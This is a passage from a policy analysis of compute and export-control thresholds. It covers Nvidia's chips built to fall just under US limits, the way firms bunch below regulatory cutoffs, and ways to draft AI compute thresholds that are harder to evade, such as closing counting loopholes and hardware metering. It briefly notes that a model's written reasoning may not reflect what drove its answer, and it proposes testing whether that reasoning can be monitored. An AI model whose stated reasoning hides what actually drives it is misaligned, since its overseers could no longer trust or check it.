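In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of chips that met two conditions. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives them as a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and a speed of at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The Bureau now expresses the second condition as *total processing performance*, or TPP:

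TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

The 2022 limit was therefore a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, whose link ran at 400 GB/s. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the A800's other main specifications were virtually the same as the A100's, and an Nvidia spokesperson said that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same to the more powerful H100 and sold the result as the H800.

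| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Met both 2022 conditions, so restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Met both 2022 conditions, so restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Above the 2023 limits; open to case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

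The link matters because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Suppose that on A100s each training step takes 90 milliseconds of calculation and 10 milliseconds of exchange. At 400 GB/s the exchange takes 15 milliseconds, so the step takes 105 milliseconds instead of 100. Engineers can reduce that loss by letting the chips calculate while they exchange data.

Nvidia's motive is well documented, since the company itself described the A800 in terms of the American threshold. The redesign arguably gave officials the slower links they had asked for, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to TechRadar's *A look at the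 unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*. The handicap forced DeepSeek's engineers to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, but they still finished the training in about two months.

The Bureau took a year to respond. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told Congress that officials knew by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were undermining the policy. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes other products. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* puts shipments of the two chips in the hundreds of thousands.

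### The 2023 revision and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link condition, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip by itself. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia had divided it into four, each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still have been about 19, so it would still have needed a licence.

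Exporters of a middle tier of data-centre chips only had to notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for any objection. The tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The revision also covered products from other companies, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

Within a month Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China. Each was just outside the middle tier:

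- The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400.
- The L20 had a density of 3.14, against a limit of 3.2.
- The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

Nvidia then released the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China with a TPP of about 4,707, below the limit of 4,800 for gaming chips. All four products were within 4 per cent of a limit, which would be very unlikely if Nvidia had designed them without considering the rule.

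This time the redesign gave officials much of what they wanted. The Bureau had said that it wanted to control chips useful for training advanced AI, and the H20 was much worse for pre-training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the later H200, which has the same processing power as the H100, has over six times as much as the H20. A Chinese developer would therefore need six or seven H20s to match one H200's processing power, and would have to pay for the extra electricity and equipment.

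The H20 was, however, better at running finished models than the chip it replaced. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it can work. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. The H20 reads about 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 about 3.35. This 19 per cent difference explains most of the advantage of more than 20 per cent that Patel and colleagues reported. Reinforcement learning later made the gap more important, because it requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts during training. The officials had chosen a measure that suited the training methods of 2023, so part of the failure was a regulatory mismatch rather than evasion.

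The volume of chips sold also made up for some of the lost performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, most of them models that Nvidia had slowed to stay below the thresholds. If all of them had been H20s, they would have provided about as much processing power as 150,000 H200s.

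### Licences, rented computing and smuggling

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision about three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it went further and allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, whose TPP is almost ten times the existing limit, according to the Institute for Progress. The January decision raised the performance of chips that China could legally buy far more than any of Nvidia's redesigns did.

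The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, so it now limits memory speed as well. One of the two chips it names, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 per cent under the limit. This is not evidence of evasion, because AMD launched the chip in 2024, before the limit existed, and officials wrote the limit with that chip in mind.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which excludes new chips made specially for China. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the exporter can send China at most half as many units as it ships to American customers.

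In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Anyone who counted only the chips that arrived might credit the American conditions with a reduction caused by Chinese policy.

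Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. The Bureau noted in its 2023 rule that some were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It asked for comments on controlling rented computing but did not adopt a general control until November 2026. The new rule requires a licence for chips that will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing circumvention through data centres in third countries.

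The rule adds together data centres that share work through a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing customers among connected sites. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster published *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), which advised operators to assess whether regulators would count their sites together and whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that followed this advice might provide less computing to Chinese companies, as officials want, or might provide the same amount from unconnected sites. The advice is evidence that firms plan around a new threshold immediately, but it doesn't show which option they choose.

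Some buyers broke the law. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced chip components through shell companies. A better performance measure would not have prevented that, because the buyers lied about who they were.

### Bunching at thresholds in other fields

The export controls involve a few companies, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Economists have studied thresholds that affect thousands of firms. They usually draw a smooth curve through the number of firms at each size, leaving out the area around the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual count just below it:

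excess = (actual number − expected number) ÷ expected number.

If the curve predicts 100 firms in that range and there are 140, the excess is 40 per cent.

In France, many labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just above. They fitted an economic model to this pattern and estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

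Part of that cluster may be due to misreporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) compared firms' tax returns with the payroll records that employers file for social security. The number of firms dropped sharply at 50 employees in the tax returns, but much less in the payroll records. Some firms had apparently reported fewer employees on their tax returns than they had. An evaluator who used only the tax returns would therefore overestimate how much the law discourages firms from growing.

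American securities law imposes stricter reporting duties on companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold) of $75 million or more. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), Ewens, Xiao and Xu found significant bunching of companies below several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. They inferred from this bunching that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4 per cent of its market value.

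Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied how companies stayed below a $75 million threshold above which they would face an expensive new audit requirement. Compared with similar firms, these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and announced more bad news. Investing less makes a company smaller, but announcing more bad news may change little about it except its share price.

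Merger law is a third example. Companies in the United States have to notify the government before a merger above a certain value. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. The contracts for these deals tended to give the parties more freedom to assign the deal a low value.

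Firms can also respond without bunching. In 2001 the United States raised its main threshold for reporting mergers from $10 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared deals that no longer required notification with larger deals that still did. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them. A $20 million deal is far below the new threshold, so a test for bunching at $50 million would miss this effect.

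Thresholds do not always produce a cluster. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010), Saez looked in American tax returns for clusters of people at incomes where the tax rate changes. He found a clear cluster at one such point in a tax credit for low earners, but only among the self-employed, and none at most of the other points. Employers report wages to the tax authority separately, whereas self-employed people largely report their own income, and Saez showed that a simple model of false reporting could explain the difference. Crossing one of these points changes the tax rate only on income beyond it, but a company that crosses a regulatory threshold faces all the new duties at once.

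### Evidence from AI developers

The equivalent test for AI would look for an unusual number of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has the best public data, but its report on compute thresholds forecasts how many models will exceed them and does not test for bunching below them. Epoch AI also knew the training compute of only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, and the other 26 could easily include those whose developers have most reason to keep the figure secret.

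Even a complete list of models might reveal little, because there are so few. Suppose a forecaster expects 10 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. By chance alone, the number would usually fall between 4 and 16. In the earlier worked example, a $20 million duty led developers to scale down 3 of 30 planned runs if they could recover half the lost value. Three extra models in that compute range would look like ordinary variation. Outsiders' estimates of compute also have wide margins of error, so a model at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear to be on the wrong side of the threshold.

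A developer that stayed below 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2025 had no American duty at that threshold to avoid. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025, a month before xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and California's law did not take effect until 2026. Anthropic's 2026 models below the threshold could in principle be a response to California's law, but the company supports a lower threshold.

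The labels that developers choose provide more direct evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI called GPT-4.5, then its largest model, "not a frontier model" in its safety report, but later removed the phrase. In April, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate safety report because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had used the label to explain why it published less, but no law at the time imposed a duty based on whether OpenAI called a model "frontier". This suggests that the label was convenient, but does not show that OpenAI chose it to evade regulation. The label would make no difference under California's law, which defines a frontier model by its training compute.

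In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. That September, the licence for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data-protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training, not the AI Act.

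The models' training compute supports that explanation. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a text model it released in the EU. The larger of the multimodal models it withheld was an extension of a 70-billion-parameter model. By the usual formula, training that base model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta thus released a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and withheld one that was probably below it. The case is good evidence that regulation can affect where a company releases a model, but it is also evidence that the compute threshold was not the cause here.

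Developers have also tuned models for tests. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had submitted an experimental version optimised for conversation. The version it released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Guha and colleagues also cite the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an AI test in 2015.

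Both companies wanted to look better than their competitors, whereas a developer trying to escape a capability trigger would have to make its model look worse. Still, these cases show that a company can submit one version of a model for testing and release another, so a regulator that relies on test scores has to confirm that it is testing the released version.

### How far the evidence carries over

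Nvidia had much more to lose than an AI developer does under current American state laws. Without a redesign, it could not have sold its best chips in a market worth billions of dollars a year. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California mainly has to publish documents and report incidents. Nvidia's behaviour is therefore a better guide to how developers would respond to a ban on models above a threshold, or to a months-long wait for a licence, than to the effects of a reporting duty.

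Nvidia also gave up little by redesigning its chip. It made the A800 by slowing one part of the A100, which kept nearly all of the chip's value for customers. A developer usually gives up more when it cuts its training compute. The closest parallel to the A800 would be a developer that moves compute from a category that counts toward the threshold to one that doesn't. Outsiders could not detect this from the total the developer reports.

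The studies of French firms and American taxpayers suggest that false or selective reporting is most likely when nobody else holds the same figures. This is a concern for compute thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. If reported figures began to cluster below 10^26, a regulator would need data-centre records to tell whether developers were training smaller models or counting less of the computation.

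California's $500 million revenue test is more like the thresholds economists have studied, and auditors already check the revenue of many large companies. But few AI developers have revenue near that figure, so a statistical test would not work there either. A regulator would have to rely on companies' internal plans.

It is also too early to expect much evidence. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, California's law in January 2026, and New York adopted the same thresholds only in March 2026. Developers plan large training runs many months ahead, so they probably chose the size of many of this year's models before they knew the final rules. The lack of a proven case of a developer shrinking a model to avoid a compute threshold is therefore weak evidence that developers won't do it. The chip controls and the studies from other fields give drafters better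 reason to expect evasion, especially where the duties are expensive and a firm can change the measured number without changing much else.

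## Drafting a threshold that is harder to evade

A threshold is easiest to evade when a developer can stay below it and still get most of the performance it wanted. In the earlier worked example, developers facing a $20 million duty shrank 1.5 of 30 planned runs if they had no substitute for the lost compute, and 15 if they could recover nine-tenths of its value. A drafter can reduce the share they can recover by closing gaps in how the law counts compute. Each remedy takes work to apply and may cover harmless models.

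### Deciding which compute counts

The most detailed official rules for counting compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not legally binding, but they set out the interpretation that the Commission will enforce. A developer generally adds up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If it generates 100 examples of synthetic data for its own use and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for generating all 100. If it merges two existing models, it counts the compute used to train both.

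When measuring a model against the threshold, developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the teacher model. Excluding safety tests is sensible, because a developer near the threshold might otherwise run fewer of them. Excluding the teacher's training is harder to justify, because much of a student model's ability comes from its teacher.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that every definition of training compute creates an incentive to comply technically while defeating its purpose. It recommends counting all compute that directly changes the parameters of a released model, and allowing exclusions only under clear criteria. A new training method that directly changes those parameters would then count until the regulator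 excluded it. Developers that use new methods would face more uncertainty, so the regulator would need to answer their questions quickly.

The Commission also accepts any estimate that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. A drafter could instead apply the threshold to the top of the estimate's error range. A developer with a 30 per cent margin would then be covered once its estimate passed about 7.7 × 10^24. This would cover some models that are below the threshold, but it would also reward developers for measuring more precisely.

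### Closing gaps in the count

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four kinds of gap and propose a remedy for each.

| Gap | Possible saving in training compute | Proposed remedy | Main cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Depends on the amount of fine-tuning | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute | Adds a second threshold at 15 per cent |
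| Reusing a model, including by distillation | Up to about tenfold | Cover every model derived from a covered one, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models | Covers many small models |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | 20 to 76 per cent | Lower a 10^26 threshold to between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 for these models | The regulator has to know how the developer built the model |
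| Spending more compute when people use the model | About a hundredfold, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it to the total | The conversion rate differs between tasks |

The 15 per cent figure comes from research on how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos use a formula in which loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15), and treat a 2 per cent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. The extra compute needed is

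0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4 per cent more, which they round up to 15. They want to exempt smaller amounts because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024 the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

That exemption is wider than it needs to be. The original developer already tracks its own compute and can easily add even small amounts of fine-tuning to the total. A law could count all of the developer's fine-tuning and exempt only small modifications by other companies.

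Distillation is harder to address. A rule that covers every student of a covered teacher also reaches developers that train a large teacher and never release it, if the regulator can find out about it. But the rule would also cover students too small to be dangerous. One compromise is to presume that a student is covered and let its developer rebut the presumption with test results.

The alternative, a threshold ten times lower for reused models, looked manageable at the end of 2024, when Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledged that the number could rise quickly, since reusing a model takes few resources. For example, a team of six built Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4. Many developers now train on other models' outputs, so the lower figure could become the general threshold in practice.

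The remedy for compute used to answer requests is the least practical. The proposed conversion would count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as a 10^26 model if its developer used 1,000 times the usual compute on each request. Officials would have to monitor how developers run hundreds of models, and the conversion rate is different for mathematics and programming. The cost of each answer already discourages developers from offering this much compute to millions of customers, but it would not stop an attacker who needs only a few answers. Testing a model with plenty of compute before release would address that risk more directly.

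### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats everything a developer or its contractors do to a model after its main pre-training run starts as part of the same model. The developer therefore can't restart the count by training in stages or releasing an update under a new name.

Other companies that modify the model face a different test. A company normally becomes a provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer, if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only its modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and manage that risk.

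Pistillo and Villalobos's formula implies that adding a third to a model's compute lowers its loss by about 4 per cent, twice the improvement they were trying to detect. The EU test therefore spares more small companies but allows larger changes. It can also miss important changes that use little compute. For example, the reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics used about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training. If another company had done that work, it would have exceeded the 15 per cent limit but not the EU's.

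The EU test is stricter when the original model's compute is secret. If a company modifying the model can neither learn nor estimate that compute, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-sixth of the limit in the example. Requiring original developers to tell their customers how much compute they used would remove this difference.

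Even a modification that uses less than a third of a model's original compute can take its total above 10^25 FLOP. A drafter could cover that case by making the modifier responsible whenever the modification takes the total over the threshold.

### When the developer has to notify the regulator

Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, so the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. A developer that expects a model to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring the model's total compute.

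Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but at that stage there is no finished model to test. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers notify officials when they commit computing resources (typically three to four weeks before training), again when training ends, and again when the model is final. The first notification would include the number and type of chips, the planned duration of training and the model's basic design.

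Early notice can also help a regulator detect evasion if developers must give it below the main threshold. Suppose developers had to report planned training runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the costly duties began at 10^26. A developer that reported a plan for 1.2 × 10^26 and then stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would leave a record of the change, and officials could ask why. The regulator would receive more notifications, but each would require only a few figures.

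### Covering models below the threshold

Developers gain less from staying below a threshold if a regulator can also designate individual models. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include a model's parameters and the size or quality of its training data. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

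In the earlier worked example, a $60 million duty led developers without substitutes to cut planned runs of up to 1.41 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer expects a 50 per cent chance of being designated even after cutting its run, the cut saves only $30 million on average, and the largest run it would cut falls to 1.19 × 10^26 FLOP. If it expects a 5 per cent chance, the largest run it would cut is still 1.39 × 10^26 FLOP.

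Developers have some reason to expect a low chance of designation. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an internal document, the Commission also gave low priority to further rules on designation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). It can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act, but this will not deter many developers if it seldom does so.

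A second trigger, such as company spending or measured capability, deters evasion best if meeting either test is enough to bring a developer under the law. If a law covers any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP or more than $1 billion in research spending, a large laboratory gains nothing by shrinking one model below the compute threshold. California's strictest duties and Anthropic's framework both apply only to developers that meet two conditions. This protects start-ups, but a large company can escape just by staying under the compute threshold.

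### Splitting one large jump into several

A drafter can also phase in the duties. Suppose a law imposes duties that cost $60 million, either all at 10^26 FLOP or in three steps of $20 million at 1, 2 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. As in the earlier example, developers plan 30 runs between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, value each tenfold increase in compute at $400 million and have no substitutes for compute.

| | One $60 million jump | Three $20 million jumps |
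|---|---|---|
| Planned runs that developers would cut (× 10^26 FLOP) | 1 to 1.41 | 1 to 1.12, 2 to 2.24 and 4 to 4.49 |
| Largest reduction in a run | 29 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Expected number of runs cut | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Duties that each cut run escapes | $60 million | $20 million |
| Total duties escaped | $270 million | $90 million |

Splitting one jump in duties into three equal steps narrows the zone of evasion around each threshold to a third of its former width on a logarithmic scale. Because there are now three zones, developers still shrink the same number of training runs to stay below a threshold. But each developer escapes only a third of the duties, and one that avoids the second or third step still owes the earlier ones.

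However, the three-step law also requires less of models between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP whose developers do not reduce training compute to avoid the rules. To impose all the duties at 10^26, the legislature would have to set the earlier steps lower, for example at 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, and cover more developers. Each extra threshold also gives companies another figure to dispute.

In line with Heim and Koessler's advice, the least burdensome duties, such as notification and basic tests, should begin at the lowest step, and outside evaluation should begin at a higher one.

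Some duties can grow gradually instead of in steps. A law could require more hours of outside testing as training compute rises, so that the cost grows by $20 million for each tenfold increase. No developer in the example would cut a run to save $20 million, because it would lose $400 million in value. A duty to publish a safety framework can't grow gradually, since a developer either has a framework or doesn't.

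### Letting developers choose their duties

Laffont and Tirole's menus of contracts suggest a way to learn what developers know about their own risk. Suppose a law offers two options. A developer can accept full duties that cost $20 million, or lighter duties that cost $5 million plus a $100 million penalty if an official test later finds a specified dangerous ability. If the developer puts the chance of that finding at p, it prefers the lighter option when

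5 + 100p < 20,

which means when p is below 15 per cent. Developers with safer models choose the lighter duties, and the others reveal by their choice that they are less confident.

The menu works only if the penalty is credible. If official tests detect half of the dangerous models, a developer will take the lighter option whenever the chance that its model is dangerous is below 30 per cent. A start-up with only $25 million to lose would take it whenever that chance is below 60 per cent, because it could not pay the full penalty. A developer may also misjudge its own model, especially if users later add tools that make it more capable. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the lighter option should never waive basic safeguards against biological misuse.

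The EU's rebuttal procedure works a little like a menu, because a developer whose model is well behind the most advanced ones has good reason to submit evidence such as test scores. The full duties continue while the Commission decides, so a developer can't delay them by submitting a weak application. The Commission also rejects the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model exempt, since the duties are meant to maintain those safeguards.

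### Updating the threshold

A legislature can change the figure itself, let an agency change it, tie it to a formula or require regular reviews.

| Method | Accuracy | Legal certainty | Main opportunity for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Falls until the legislature acts | High | Each amending bill |
| Delegated rule | Depends on whether the agency uses its power | Medium | The agency's decision to act |
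| Automatic index | High for following the largest models, poor for a fixed danger | High if the agency announces the figure early | The original formula |
| Periodic review | High if the agency has good data | Low if reviews are frequent | Every review |

An agency that has the power to update a threshold quickly may not use it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold by delegated act as technology changes. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), yet the figure was still 10^25 in September. California's law requires only an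 annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and the figure stays in the statute until the legislature amends it.

Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But developers often keep their compute secret, and a single very large run would raise the threshold for everybody else. They therefore also consider an index based on the growth of many leading models.

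An index of this kind suits a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it would move the threshold in the wrong direction for a law against a fixed danger. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, a threshold the agency resets every year can be up to six times too high. Resetting it every six months reduces the maximum error to a factor of about 2.4.

The twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend alongside an index would give companies two chances a year to lobby for a more favorable figure. Companies already lobby over the choice of measure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute for now but asks for an alternative based on capabilities. Frequent changes also make it hard for a developer to know which duties will apply to a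 training run planned months ahead. A law could apply the figure in force when the developer commits its computing resources, although some developers would then hurry to start before an expected change.

Expert advice can also become outdated quickly. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 so officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the Commission had done so, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would have had to designate them one by one.

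For a law that targets the most advanced models, the best compromise is probably an index that the agency announces a year ahead and can correct if it gives an absurd result. For a law against a specific danger, regular reviews based on capability tests make more sense.

### Checking compute through hardware

A developer can still report a false total even if the counting rule has no gaps. The simplest check is to require two estimates, one based on the chips and one based on the model's design.

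Suppose a developer reports 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on its model's parameters and training data. If it ran 20,000 chips for 150 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, an estimate based on chip use gives about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures differ by 8 per cent, which is well within the Commission's margin, but they fall on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold. Comparing them can therefore expose a developer that hides half its compute, but not one that hides 5 per cent.

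Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An efficient developer could produce such a model as well as one that underreported its compute, so an unusual score can justify an inquiry but not a penalty.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related ways to monitor or control computing. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records, which include the type of chip and hours of use. But one company's records don't show what a customer did elsewhere, and billing records don't cover developers that own their data centres.

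Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. It was 95 per cent accurate in one test on ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even if no customers did so, it would raise false alarms. If 200 of 10,000 large computing jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of the training jobs and 95 per cent of the rest, it flags 190 training jobs and 490 others.

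The most ambitious proposal is to put a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's control software can reach them. Ansari considers the counters useful mainly when companies cooperate. Stronger designs would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure or spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip.

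In 2026 none of the stronger designs had a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Developers could still do some training on older chips without meters.

A perfect meter could count a chip's operations, but it could not by itself show whether they trained the model, generated synthetic data or answered customers' questions. To check how the compute was used, a regulator would have to compare the meter's total with the developer's own records of each job.

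A drafter can already require developers to keep those records and can empower the regulator to obtain matching ones from data-centre operators. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud companies, so a new law should grant that authority explicitly.

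## Disclosure to the public

Disclosure is the lightest of the common requirements for developers who meet a law's threshold, because it leaves them free to train and release the models they want. It is the core of the AI laws in California and New York. Whether it reduces harm depends on whether developers have the information, report it truthfully and give it to people who can act on it.

### Three levels of disclosure

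Guha and colleagues divide disclosures into those about an institution, a system and a single prediction.

| Level | Example | What the work involves | Cost rises with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | A government agency's public list of its AI uses | Finding every system and deciding which ones count as AI | The number of offices |
| System | A model's test scores, or a description of its training data | Running tests and keeping records during development | The number of models and updates |
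| Single prediction | A lender's reasons for refusing a loan, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Explaining each decision | The number of decisions |

A thorough report on one system seems to take weeks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave AI companies four to six weeks to answer 100 questions about their main models.

Explaining individual predictions can cost far more, because a large platform may make millions of them a day. If it makes ten million and each automated explanation costs a tenth of a cent, the explanations cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. If one explanation in 10,000 leads to a query that takes an employee ten minutes, the platform also needs about 21 full-time staff. Credit law avoids most of this expense because lenders must give reasons only for adverse decisions.

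### Whether developers have the information

Some disclosure rules call for forecasts. US federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments direct developers to outline a project's potential risks, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it. Securities law protects companies from liability for some forecasts that turn out to be wrong. An AI law could similarly protect developers who publish the tests and assumptions behind their forecasts.

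Explanations of a model's behaviour are harder to supply. Researchers usually distinguish interpretability, an account of how a model works in general, from explainability, the reasons for one output. In 2024 Guha and colleagues found many competing methods and little agreement on how to measure success. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect what determined the answer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how their models score on tests of whether this reasoning is faithful and whether it helps people monitor the model. A legislature can require those scores, but it can't yet expect developers to guarantee that each explanation is correct.

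Large models learn from trillions of tokens, so requiring companies to describe or value every item of training data would be prohibitively expensive. Wan and colleagues ask for much less in their index, such as the five largest sources of each kind of data. Even so, IBM was the only company to name its licensed sources. IBM met all 34 of the index's criteria on data, computing and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

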